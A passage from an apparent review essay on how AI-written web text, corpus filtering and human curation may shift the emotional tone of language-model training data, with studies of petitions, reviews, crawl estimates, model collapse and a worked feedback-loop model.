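Dolezal and colleagues tested whether text length, web formatting, model and language affect detection, but they did not test tone or genre. A direct test of tone would have several models write a plain and a cheerful version of the same pages, then compare how often the detector catches each. Pangram gave the researchers a grant to use its detector, and they say they applied for the grant only after choosing the detector.

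### Petitions before and after an AI tool

Sampling one page per host also made it impossible to compare a site before and after it adopted AI. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for Change.org, where people post petitions and collect signatures. In 2023 the site added a tool that turns a short description of a cause into a full draft.

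Corpus and colleagues compared the tone of 237,020 petitions from before the tool was available with 182,229 from 2024, when it was available in all four countries they studied. They used VADER, the rule-based scorer described earlier, to measure the proportion of each sentence that was positive, neutral or negative, then averaged these proportions over the sentences in each petition. This avoids VADER's tendency to give long texts extreme scores.

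After the tool arrived, petitions contained a higher proportion of positive language and a lower proportion of neutral language. The negative proportion stayed centred near 0.1 but varied less from petition to petition. Corpus and colleagues call the increase in positive sentiment modest and give no figure for its size.

The wording of titles suggests one way positive sentiment could rise without people complaining less. "Stop" and "let" were among the most common verbs in titles before the tool was introduced, while "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent afterwards. Someone who might once have written "Stop the bus cuts" could now post "Implement a reliable bus service", which expresses the same grievance but sounds more constructive.

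This design answers part of the genre objection. Every text is a petition on the same site, so a surplus of AI-written company blogs can't explain the change. The design also avoids the problem of a detector that reacts to cheerful writing, because Corpus and colleagues compared all the petitions from each period without first sorting them into human-written and AI-written.

The subjects of the petitions could still have changed. Corpus and colleagues sorted the petitions into 13 topics and found almost the same mix before and after the tool's launch (Cramér's V was 0.064, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). But that check ends in December 2023, and the later petitions in the tone comparison are from 2024, an election year, which might have brought petitions on different subjects.

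Comparing two periods also can't separate the tool's effect from that of other changes between them, including the growing use of ChatGPT outside the site. Corpus and colleagues addressed this by using Australia as a comparison. The United States, Britain and Canada got the full tool in October 2023, but Australia didn't get it until late December, so Australian petitions from 2 October to 15 December show what might have happened without it. If a measure rose by 3 points in the other three countries and by 1 point in Australia, the estimated effect of access is 2 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, works if the countries would have followed the same trend without the tool.

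With this method they found that access to the tool added about 54 words to the median petition, which had been 110 words long. It also raised the reading level by 1.5 school grades and made petitions more similar to one another. By the last of the eleven weeks, their own detector classed 67.9% of petitions in the three countries as AI-generated, compared with 27.7% in Australia.

They did not apply the method to tone, although they had the data. They also compared first and second petitions by the same people, which would rule out a change in who was writing, but only for features such as length and vocabulary. The evidence that the tool made petitions more positive is therefore weaker than the evidence that it made them longer. It still supports the web study, because it shows a rise in positivity within a single genre.

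The petitions also show how one company's choices can shape a whole genre. The tool used one model and one set of hidden instructions, so a small change to either could affect the tone of most new petitions. Change.org has since made the tool harder to avoid, and by early 2026 some visitors to its home page had to use AI to start a petition.

### Reviews that became more negative

Evidence from online reviews suggests the opposite. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) examined 13.8 million reviews of businesses posted on Trustpilot in 2023 and 2024. They studied the week after OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model, when AI-written reviews became cheaper or better. They used verified reviews as a comparison group because these are harder to fake, since Trustpilot links them to a confirmed purchase or experience.

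After these events, unverified reviews had more one-star ratings and fewer five-star ratings than verified ones. The effect was modest, and most of it came from the releases of new models. Lerman and colleagues think firms may be using AI to attack their competitors. They acknowledge that Trustpilot, which removes reviews it judges to be fake, may be better at catching false praise than false complaints. In that case, the remaining reviews would look more negative than those submitted.

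Other research cited in the paper found that AI-written reviews often carry higher ratings than authentic ones. The difference may lie in who is using the model and why. A restaurant owner can ask for praise of their own restaurant or a complaint about a rival's. A model's default cheerfulness matters little when the user has already decided whether the review should be positive, so making text easier to produce can add negative writing to the web as well as positive.

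Star ratings are also an imperfect guide to tone, and Lerman and colleagues did not measure the wording of the reviews. An AI-written one-star review might say, "While the staff were friendly, the food did not meet our expectations," where a furious customer would use harsher words. If models write many such reviews, average ratings could fall while the language of complaints becomes milder.

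## Crawl studies: how much AI-written text reaches a training corpus

A cheerful web page can influence later models only if developers train on it. Some AI companies crawl the web themselves, but many training corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that publishes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. Estimates of the share of AI-written text in these snapshots range from 10% to 50%, mostly because researchers count different things.

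### Old pages, new pages and articles

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest estimate. In a random sample of 10,000 English pages from the July 2026 snapshot, 10% showed signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing. Many pages in a snapshot are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release, the share was 35%, about what Dolezal and colleagues found for newly archived sites. Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes that only 10–15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random selection. Blogs and news sites, for example, are more likely to date their pages than a plumber is to date a home page.

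Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* gives the highest estimate. Graphite is a marketing firm that helps companies attract visitors from search engines and chatbots. Its researchers took about 55,400 dated English articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results of three commercial AI detectors. The share of new articles that were mostly AI-written reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's launch and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

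Graphite's count covers only articles and list-style articles whose page code labels them as articles. It excludes shop pages, forums and home pages, and probably overrepresents publishers who focus on search traffic. Graphite suggests that the share of AI-written articles stopped growing because they rank poorly in search. Its explanation deserves more caution than its count because the firm sells advice on search ranking. The count uses other companies' detectors, and the data is published.

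The AI-written share of the web can keep rising even when the AI-written share of new articles is steady. Suppose the web has 100 human-written pages when chatbots arrive and gains 20 a year, half of them AI-written. After four years, 40 of the 180 pages (22%) are AI-written, and the share is still rising, though by less each year.

Common Crawl also misses pages behind logins and paywalls. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) pointed out that some paywalled sites, whose articles people presumably wrote, block Common Crawl. Studies of the archive may therefore overstate the AI share of everything online. This bias matters less for training data, because a corpus built from Common Crawl lacks the same pages.

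### Correcting for detector errors

The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* by Visokay, Pan and colleagues, covers 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. Like Pew's 10%, its headline figure describes all the pages in a snapshot, old and new, but the study also corrects for detector errors.

If a share θ of pages is AI-written, and a detector catches a share *s* of those pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of human pages, then it flags θ*s* + (1 − θ)*f* of all pages. Therefore

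θ = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The open version of Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when almost all web text was human-written, and caught 72% of the AI text in one benchmark. If it flagged 25% of later pages, the estimated AI share would be (25 − 4.5) / (72 − 4.5), or about 30%. Visokay and Pan's team made the same kind of correction with a Bayesian model, which treats the error rates as uncertain. The model estimates the share separately for each combination of language, page length, domain type and position in the web's link network, then weights the estimates by the number of pages of each kind.

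The estimated share for August 2026 was about 24% (95% credible interval 22.9–24.4%). It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. This acceleration is hard to reconcile with a plateau in new articles, which would slow growth. Both findings could be right if AI writing is spreading from articles to other kinds of page, or if site owners are rewriting old pages with models.

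The study grouped domains into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a domain by the links it receives from other domains, giving more weight to links from well-linked ones. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most central domains, such as Wikimedia and the European Union's site, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central. The two lowest tiers contain 70.5% of pages and account for 78.8% of the growth in AI text since December 2021. A developer who samples pages at random will therefore collect mostly pages from small sites with few incoming links, where AI text is most common.

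The true uncertainty is larger than the narrow interval suggests. The model combines two detectors, but by its estimate the second, Binoculars, flagged AI-written web pages hardly more often than human-written ones. The result therefore depends almost entirely on open Pangram, and on whether it detects as large a share of AI text on real web pages as in benchmarks. If that share were 60% instead of 72%, the 30% in the example above would become 37%.

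Pew found AI text on 10% of English pages, while *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates 32.8% for English-only pages, using the same archive and the same open detector. Neither study explains the gap. Correcting Pew's figure for a false-alarm rate of 1% and a catch rate of 72% raises it only to about 13%. The choice of pages probably matters more. *The uneven rise* counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which were 58% of all pages captured. If the other 42% contained no AI text, its estimate would fall to 19% of all pages.

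Text extraction may account for much of the rest. Pew apparently ran its detector on Common Crawl's ready-made text files. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found in *The FineWeb Datasets* that these files retain too many menus and too much boilerplate. A detector may miss an AI-written paragraph surrounded by menu items. Developers usually try to remove menus and very short pages too, so the higher estimate is probably closer to the share in their training data.

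### Sites written almost entirely by models

These studies count a page as AI-written even if a person wrote it and a model edited it heavily. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) instead looked for whole sites of mostly machine-written prose. They scored 15 pages from each site with Binoculars and trained a simple classifier on the spread of the scores. Combining pages made an unreliable detector much more accurate. The method wrongly flagged about 1 in 800 sites from 2014, which people must have written, and it rarely flagged sites where a model had only polished human text.

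Of the 117,069 sites that He and Govindan examined, 7.3% were mostly machine-written. The share was 2.0% among sites first archived in late 2022, 25.0% for early 2025 and 20.9% for early 2026. The drop in 2026 may be a failure of detection, because the method missed every test site they made with several newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They treat all these figures as lower bounds.

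About 80% of the machine-written sites had a clear financial motive, such as selling a service or showing advertisements, compared with 60% of other sites. In one group of 18 sites that shared an advertising account, each site credited all its articles to one invented author, and together the sites held more than 290,000 posts. Commercial writing was already cheerful before chatbots, so the higher share of commercial sites supports the idea that genre explains part of the positive tone of AI-written pages. Of 34,172 sites with enough pages from before and after ChatGPT's launch, 14% shifted clearly towards machine-like text.

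| Study | What it counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages in a snapshot | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | July 2026 | 35% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pages in all languages, corrected for errors | August 2026 | 24% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | English-only pages, corrected for errors | August 2026 | 33% |
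| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI-written | Early 2026 | 50% |
| He and Govindan | Newly archived English sites, mostly machine-written | Early 2026 | 21% |

### From crawl to corpus

Developers discard most of what a crawler collects. One of the best-documented examples is FineWeb, an open corpus that Penedo and colleagues built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They extracted the main text of each page, blocked adult sites, kept only English pages, and removed garbled or repetitive text. This left 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Removing near-duplicates cut the total to 20 trillion. Further filters cut it to 15 trillion by dropping pages with placeholder text, too many repeated or very short lines, or too few lines ending in punctuation.

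None of these steps is designed to detect AI text, but several change how much of it remains. Restricting the corpus to English-only pages would raise the AI share from 24% to 33%, by the estimates in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. Dropping short pages would also raise it, because 30% of pages with at least 300 words contain AI text, compared with 15% of those under 150 words. This step could remove a restaurant owner's two-sentence closure notice but keep a chatbot's long farewell post. Giving extra weight to government, university or other central sites would lower the AI share.

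Deduplication probably raises it. FineWeb's method compares the five-word sequences in two pages. If *J* is the share of sequences they have in common, the chance that the method treats the pages as duplicates is

1 − (1 − *J*⁸)¹⁴.

The chance that the method treats two pages as duplicates is 77% when *J*, their overlap in five-word sequences, is 0.75, and 5% when *J* is 0.5. If fifty sites print the same agency report word for word, the method keeps roughly one copy. If each site has a model rewrite the report first, the versions share far fewer five-word sequences and most of them survive. The corpus could then contain as many as fifty cheerful rewrites and only one copy of the plain original.

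Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates within each crawl snapshot but not across snapshots. A page that stays online for years can therefore enter the corpus many times, which favours long-lived pages, many of which predate chatbots. They had tried removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots, but this discarded up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. In the old snapshot they examined, the remaining text was worse than the discarded text, with more advertisements and lists of keywords.

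Mixing snapshots from different years dilutes AI text much further. If a developer drew equally on all 71 snapshots from 2019 to 2026, about 6% of the pages would contain AI text, assuming steady growth between the dates for which Visokay and Pan's team report rates. Given the gap in tone that Dolezal and colleagues measured, this AI text would raise the share of positive pages by about two percentage points, compared with nine for the newest snapshot alone. Using only snapshots up to November 2022 would exclude nearly all the AI text, but also everything people have written since.

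A developer could also filter out AI text. A detector that catches 72% of AI pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human pages would cut the AI share from 24% to about 8%. But false alarms are much more common on some pages. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of older pages that mixed English with another language. Better detectors are also expensive at this scale. He and Govindan spent about $300 to classify 100,000 sites with Binoculars, and they estimate that Pangram's commercial detector would have cost more than $100,000.

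### Do quality filters favour AI-written text?

Many developers also use a trained classifier to score each page for quality, and keep the best. To make FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a classifier to predict these ratings and kept pages that scored 3 or more, about 9% of the corpus. If Llama 3 gave higher ratings to tidy explanations of the kind that models write, the classifier may have learned to do the same.

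*GneissWeb* (2025) describes a filter trained on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 of bad. Mixtral-8x7B wrote 95% of the good examples, which included textbooks, stories and blog posts. The bad examples were all web pages that a larger Mixtral model had rated poorly. A classifier can separate these two groups partly by recognising a model's style, and it would then give higher scores to AI-written web pages in that style. Mixtral-8x7B was also one of the models in the rewriting chains of Perez and colleagues, where freer tasks ended with more positive text, so the filter might also give higher scores to text with some of that positive tone.

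The size of any advantage AI-written pages have in passing filters is unknown. A direct test would run human and AI-written pages on the same subjects through a filter and compare how many pass. But passing is clearly easy for fluent machine text. He and Govindan examined only pages that had passed the quality filter of Dolma, another open training corpus, so every machine-written site in their count has at least 15 pages that this filter accepts. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that FineWeb's filters kept 3% of pages of random word chains from a tool that traps AI crawlers, while a filter for programming code kept 94% of the output of a tool that supplies faulty code.

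Even if quality filters favour AI text, they could make a corpus less cheerful by changing the mix of genres. FineWeb-Edu contains relatively more writing about education and history than FineWeb, and less about business, entertainment, travel and real estate. Many of the pages it leaves out exist to sell something. The effect on tone could be large, because the filter discards more than 90% of FineWeb's text.

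### Do toxicity filters make a corpus more positive?

Toxicity filters remove abusive text, most of which is negative, so they could make a corpus more positive even if it contained no AI writing. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes three main kinds, which block web addresses, match lists of words, or apply a trained classifier. For C4, an older corpus, Google discarded any page with a word from a "bad words" list. The makers of Dolma used classifiers to detect hateful and sexual content.

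These filters don't target bad news. "The restaurant closes for good on Friday 12 June" contains nothing abusive, so it would pass, while a furious review full of swearing might not. The filters may also remove more text from or about some groups than others. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites two studies in which detoxifying training data removed text in minority dialects and text that mentions minority identities. Some of that text may describe discrimination or distress without being abusive.

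Filtering can also affect what a model recognises. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on differently filtered versions of a corpus. Models trained on data heavily filtered for toxicity wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying it. Quality filtering made models more likely to write toxic text and better at identifying it. A model that has seen little hostile writing may therefore be polite but poor at noticing hostility, although the experiment did not test whether it also becomes more cheerful.

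*Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compared models' internal representations with recordings of human brain activity and found a closer match for positive sentences than for negative ones. It suggests that this is because toxicity filtering leaves training data more positive, but that is a guess, since the study did not measure the sentiment of any training data.

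The possible effect of a toxicity filter can be estimated from Dolezal and colleagues' data, in which 34% of human-written pages are positive. If a filter removed 5% of those pages, none of them positive, the positive share would rise to 35.8%. To match the nine-point rise that AI text could cause in the newest snapshot, the filter would have to remove 21% of the pages, again none of them positive. Unless toxicity filters remove a very large share of pages, they probably affect average tone less than AI text or the choice of genres does. They may matter more to the supply of angry writing, which is rare to begin with.

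Measuring the tone of a corpus before and after each filter would settle the question, and the tools already exist. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used a RoBERTa classifier to score sentences in BabyLM, a small collection of simple, child-oriented text, and in the corpus used to train BERT, an early Google language model. BabyLM was less neutral, and it was usually more negative in sentences that mentioned groups subject to stereotypes. It also had somewhat more joy and surprise, as measured by a word list. The comparison shows that the choice of sources alone can change a corpus's emotional tone, though it did not concern AI text.

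### Text that developers add on purpose

Developers also train on synthetic data, which is text they have deliberately produced with models. For example, they may have a model rephrase existing web pages in a cleaner style or write new textbooks or stories. Cosmopedia, the source of the good examples for GneissWeb's filter, is an open collection of model-written textbooks and stories.

If the pattern from the rewriting chains holds, rephrased pages will keep more of their sources' tone, while freely written stories will be more positive. But if a developer asks for "clear and engaging" text, either method may produce more positive writing.

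Developers know which synthetic documents they added, so they can measure the tone of those documents, change the instructions used to generate them, or use fewer of them. AI text collected through a crawl isn't labeled. Penedo and colleagues say that all of FineWeb comes from Common Crawl, so any AI text in it was included by accident.

Outsiders can rarely determine how much AI-written text a commercial model was trained on. Penedo and colleagues noted in 2024 that the developers of Llama 3 and Mixtral had released the models but not their training corpora, and that companies often treat their data selection methods as trade secrets. An estimate of AI text on the web is a poor guide to the amount in any particular model's corpus, which could be far lower if the developer relies on older web snapshots, or far higher if it adds synthetic data.

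### Which text do readers reward?

Readers can affect a corpus too, because some developers have used popularity to choose pages. WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, included only pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. OpenAI then used WebText to train a quality filter for GPT-3's data. If readers reward cheerful writing, choosing pages by popularity can make a corpus more cheerful.

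Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, examined nearly a million LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026. They scored each post with open Pangram from 0 (human) to 1 (AI-generated), then compared posts by the same author. A post that scored 0.1 higher received 1.5% more reactions and comments. Greater length accounted for 60% of this association and fewer web links for another 34%, so readers may not have been responding to anything specific to AI writing.

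With other features held constant, a fully positive post got about 35% more engagement than a neutral one by the same author. But posts with higher AI scores were very slightly less positive than the same author's other posts, by 0.4% of a standard deviation for each 0.1 rise in the score.

This result is evidence against a general positivity bias in AI-written web text. Wu and colleagues used a sentiment classifier similar to the one in Dolezal and colleagues' web study, but they held the author and platform constant, and the large gap in tone disappeared. Genre and authorship may therefore explain much of the gap on the wider web. But people choose which posts to write with AI, and they may write their happiest announcements themselves. LinkedIn posts may also already be so upbeat that using AI makes them little more positive.

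The study also suggests that AI may increase the amount of text online by leading authors to post more often. Authors whose AI scores rose by at least 0.1 over the period posted 10.7% more often in its second half, while those whose scores barely changed posted 5.7% less often. But authors whose scores fell also posted 4.5% more often, so posting did not simply rise with AI use. The data are also observational, so they can't establish that AI use caused the increase.

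Little of this text reaches Common Crawl directly, because its crawler can't read pages behind a login. Readers' preferences may also differ between platforms. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which negative posts about political events spread further on Twitter than positive ones, so selecting Twitter posts by popularity could make a corpus more negative.

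## Mathematical models of retraining: when a tone grows and when it settles

In a retraining loop, a cheerful tone may grow with each generation or settle at some level. Most of the mathematics for predicting which will happen comes from research on a separate problem, model collapse.

### Why rare writing disappears first

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) traces model collapse mainly to sampling. Suppose one closure notice in 1,000 is furious. If a model that has learned this rate exactly writes 1,000 notices, there is a 37% chance that none of them is furious. If the next model then trains only on those notices, neither it nor any later model can learn that furious ones exist. Rare kinds of writing disappear first because a sample is most likely to miss them. Without fresh human text, common kinds eventually disappear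 too, until every output is the same.

To test this, they trained a small language model from Meta on a collection of real text, had it write a replacement collection, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text (a lower score means better prediction). Later generations scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the decline was minor. The later models also made errors that the first would not have made. Given a passage about English church towers, one later model wrote about a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires.

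Collapse reduces variety, but it doesn't by itself make the average more positive. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simplified language model. On average, each generation keeps the original proportions. If the model is repeatedly retrained with no human text, the chance that one kind of output eventually replaces all others equals its original share. For example, if 34% of human pages are upbeat, there is a 34% chance that all pages end up upbeat and a 66% chance that none do.

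In their formulas, the probability that two random outputs differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/*n* each generation, where *n* is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, this probability takes about 693 generations to halve, but with ten it takes about seven. Sampling error is therefore a much greater threat to rare phrases than to the balance between upbeat and plain pages.

Real systems often favour likely words over unlikely ones, which gives collapse a direction. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, note that a low "temperature", a setting that reduces randomness, removes rare content from the text that later models learn from. If a temperature of 0.5 applied to the choice between an upbeat and a plain page, it would square the odds and cut the upbeat share from 34% to 21%. A low temperature pushes text towards whichever tone is already more common,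 so if most web pages are plain, it could make the web plainer.

### Adding text instead of replacing it

In the main experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, each new collection of training text replaced the last. On the web, old pages often stay online, and developers can keep old crawls. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared replacing text with accumulating it. They trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size.

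Later models became worse at predicting the original stories when the new stories replaced the old ones, but did at least as well as the first when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones. Models trained on growing collections of purely synthetic text still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger amount of text does not fully explain the difference.

They also proved a version of the result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Let *E* be the first model's expected error. After *n* generations, the error is *nE* if each batch of data replaces the last. If the batches accumulate, it is

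*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds 1.65*E*. The *n*th batch makes up only 1/*n* of the data, so its random errors move the fitted line only 1/*n* as far, and squaring that gives 1/*n*². After ten generations, the error is 10*E* with replacement and 1.55*E* with accumulation.

This is strong evidence against the most alarming predictions of collapse, but the experiments used no human writing, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories. In a test with images of faces, errors still rose slowly under accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Xie and Hu's review also lists work in which a small proportion of synthetic data caused collapse. Some of this disagreement is about what "model collapse" means, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues count at least four phenomena that researchers call by that name.

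The proof assumes random errors, which partly cancel, but a positivity bias pushes every batch in the same direction. In the regression formula, a constant push *b* moves the fitted line by *b*/2 in the second generation, *b*/3 in the third, and so on. These steps add up to 1.9*b* after ten generations and 4.2*b* after 100, and the total has no upper limit. Accumulating data can therefore prevent collapse while the tone still drifts slowly.

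### When people choose what to publish

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) identifies one source of such a push: people rarely publish everything a model produces. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, users pick one to enlarge, and the public training dataset JourneyDB contains the pictures they picked. Similarly, a restaurant owner might ask a model for four closure notices and post the warmest one.

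In their model, the probability that someone picks draft *x* is proportional to *e*^*r*(*x*), where *r* is the reward, or how much people like the draft. If people choose among very many drafts, and the next model learns the distribution of chosen drafts exactly, its probabilities are

*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) × *e*^*r*(*x*) / *Z*ₜ,

where *Z*ₜ is the average of *e*^*r* over the current model's outputs. This has the same form as the solution for preference tuning. Ferbach and colleagues show that *t* rounds of choosing and retraining have the same effect as tuning the first model once with β = 1/*t*. Developers could therefore move a model towards popular tastes simply by training it to predict published text, without any reward model.

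The effect is weaker when people choose among fewer drafts. Suppose 34% of drafts are upbeat, and people prefer an upbeat draft to a plain one 55% of the time. One round raises the upbeat share to 36% if they choose between two drafts and to 39% if they choose among very many.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that a retraining loop with no human text converges on only the outputs with the highest reward. Even a slight but consistent preference for upbeat drafts would eventually leave only upbeat text. This loop loses variety, as one driven by sampling error does, but in a predictable direction.

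When each round includes human text, the average reward stays above its level in that text, but the model's outputs can drift only a limited distance from it. The proof of this limit requires curated AI text to make up less than half of the corpus if people choose between two drafts, and less than a quarter if they choose among four. Human text may still limit the drift beyond those thresholds, but the proof doesn't cover those cases.

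Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on small images, using a simulated chooser that kept 2,500 of every 50,000. When the chooser favoured aeroplanes, the model produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. When it favoured any picture that a classifier recognised with confidence, the mix of subjects still became uneven, because some subjects are easier to recognise. Similarly, people who choose drafts only for clarity could make text more cheerful if the clearer drafts are also warmer. Adding real images kept the subjects roughly balanced, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

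### An illustration with two kinds of page

The following model applies this mechanism to tone. It is an illustration with rough inputs and should not be read as a forecast. Every page is either upbeat or plain. The upbeat share is *c* in the current corpus and *h* in human writing, and λ is the AI-written share of the next corpus. Tuning and users' choices together multiply the odds of an upbeat page by *k*. A model trained on the current corpus therefore produces published text with an upbeat share of

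T(*c*) = *kc* / (1 − *c* + *kc*),

and the upbeat share of the next corpus is

(1 − λ)*h* + λT(*c*).

Treating the average sentiment scores that Dolezal and colleagues report as shares of upbeat pages gives *h* = 0.34 and *k* = 4.6. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* gives λ = 0.24. In a corpus of human text alone, the odds of an upbeat page are 0.34/0.66, or 0.52. Multiplying by 4.6 gives odds of 2.37, so 70% of the first model's published text is upbeat. The upbeat share of the next corpus is then 0.76 × 0.34 + 0.24 × 0.70 = 0.43.

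| AI share of corpus (λ) | Upbeat share after one generation | After two | Resting point | Upbeat share of AI text at resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first row matches a corpus drawn equally from crawls made since 2019, and the third uses the AI share that Dolezal and colleagues found among new sites and Pew Research Center found among dated pages. The upbeat share settles in every row except the last, where there is no human text and the share approaches 1, as Ferbach and colleagues' theorem predicts.

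At today's AI share, most of the increase comes in the first generation. Feedback from later generations adds only about two percentage points, because human writing makes up three-quarters of every corpus. Near the level where the upbeat share settles, a one-point increase in one corpus raises the share in the next by 0.16 points. Even if every AI-written page were upbeat, the corpus would be 50% upbeat.

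The AI share matters more, and it is growing. If it kept rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, the latest rate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, it would reach half in late 2029. The resting point would then be 0.61, and feedback would account for about nine points of the increase.

In the same model, tone can drift when text accumulates without new human writing. Suppose a corpus starts with one batch of human text, and each new language model adds a batch of the same size. After nine additions, 84% of the corpus is upbeat. The original text remains and may prevent collapse, but it is only a tenth of the total.

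### If the assumptions change

If genre accounts for half of the measured gap in tone between AI-written and human pages, *k* falls to 2.1, and at λ = 0.24 the corpus settles at 0.40 instead of 0.45.

A modest preference among raters can produce a *k* of 4.6. Ideal tuning with β = 0.1 does so when raters prefer an upbeat draft to a plain one 54% of the time. If *k* came only from people choosing among many drafts, they would have to prefer the upbeat one 82% of the time. The assumption that each generation receives the same push is less secure, because raters may tire of cheerfulness as it becomes more common, or developers may tune every model to the same tone whatever the corpus contains. In the latter case, if 70% of each model's output were upbeat, the upbeat share of the corpus would reach 0.43 in the first generation and stay there.

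Developers can also reverse the drift. If *k* fell to 1, so that each model reproduced the tone of its corpus, the upbeat share would fall from 0.45 to 0.37 in one generation and 0.35 in the next. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived would have this effect if developers could apply it to tone. Returning a model to the human level immediately would require a stronger correction. With a corpus at 0.45, tuning would have to cut the odds of an upbeat page by about 36%.

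A developer could instead filter the human text. With λ at 0.24 and 70% of the AI text upbeat, choosing human text that is only 23% upbeat would keep the corpus at 0.34. The corpus would have a normal average tone but an unusual mix of human writing, because the chosen text would be less upbeat than human writing usually is.

The model also assumes that successors fully inherit the tone of their corpus. If they inherited none of it, and tuning alone determined their tone, the corpus would settle at 0.43. Full inheritance adds only two points to the average tone of the corpus, but it affects the models more, raising the upbeat share from 34% to 45% in a base model's output and from 70% to 79% in a tuned model's.

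Human writers may also pick up the tone of the corpus. If their writing is 80% their own tone and 20% the corpus average, the resting point at λ = 0.24 rises from 0.45 to 0.47. With an even split, it rises to 0.53. Imitation raises the resting point, as a larger AI share does, because it leaves less independent human writing to hold the average down.

The outcome is very different if human writing drifts towards the corpus average. Suppose it moves a tenth of the way there in each generation, and nothing pulls it back to its original tone. After ten generations, 53% of the corpus and 44% of human writing are upbeat, and both shares are still rising. Eventually both approach 100%, even though the share of AI text never changes. Human text stabilises the loop only if some of it remains independent of the models.

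### When tastes change or differ

People's tastes may change along with their writing. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (October 2026), Wei, Xie and colleagues extended Ferbach and colleagues' model so that exposure to a generative model's output gradually changes what people like. They cite earlier experiments in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' opinions.

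In each round of this model, people's preferences move a fixed fraction of the way towards the average features of the newest AI model's output. Without human data, any kind of output with a large enough early advantage takes over. People see more of it, come to like it more and choose it more often, which makes it still more common. The outcome depends on the starting point, so a loop could lock in a dry tone as firmly as a cheerful one.

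In an experiment with images, simulated users who began with a preference for aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplane images from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the users began with a preference for cats, cat images came to dominate. When 90% of each training set consisted of real images, the mix of image subjects stayed nearly balanced whichever preference the users began with. The researchers also ran experiments with GPT-2 on news topics, but did not study tone.

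They prove that with enough human data, the system settles at the same point wherever it starts. Even for very weak preferences, the proof requires synthetic data to make up less than a sixth of the corpus, so it does not cover the current estimate of 24% for the web. The system may still settle above that limit. In the two-outcome model, the system has a single resting point at each AI share below 100% if *k* stays fixed. Even if changing tastes raised *k*, no more than 50% of the corpus could be upbeat at today's AI share, provided that human writing did not change.

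Opposed tastes can also keep one tone from taking over completely. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) studied retraining loops in which some people choose by different standards. They focused mainly on sabotage by a rival company, but their mathematics also applies to honest disagreement. If the two groups' rewards are negatively correlated, the majority's average reward is no longer guaranteed to keep rising.

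In the two-outcome model, suppose three-quarters of people favour upbeat drafts, with *k* = 4.6, and one-quarter favour plain drafts just as strongly. Even with no human text, the loop settles at 89% upbeat instead of 100%. As plain drafts become rarer, the minority's choices increase the share of plain drafts by a larger factor, which keeps those drafts from disappearing. Readers who want blunt reviews or dry news could therefore keep some of that writing in circulation, as long as models still produce drafts for them to choose.

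### Several models writing the same web

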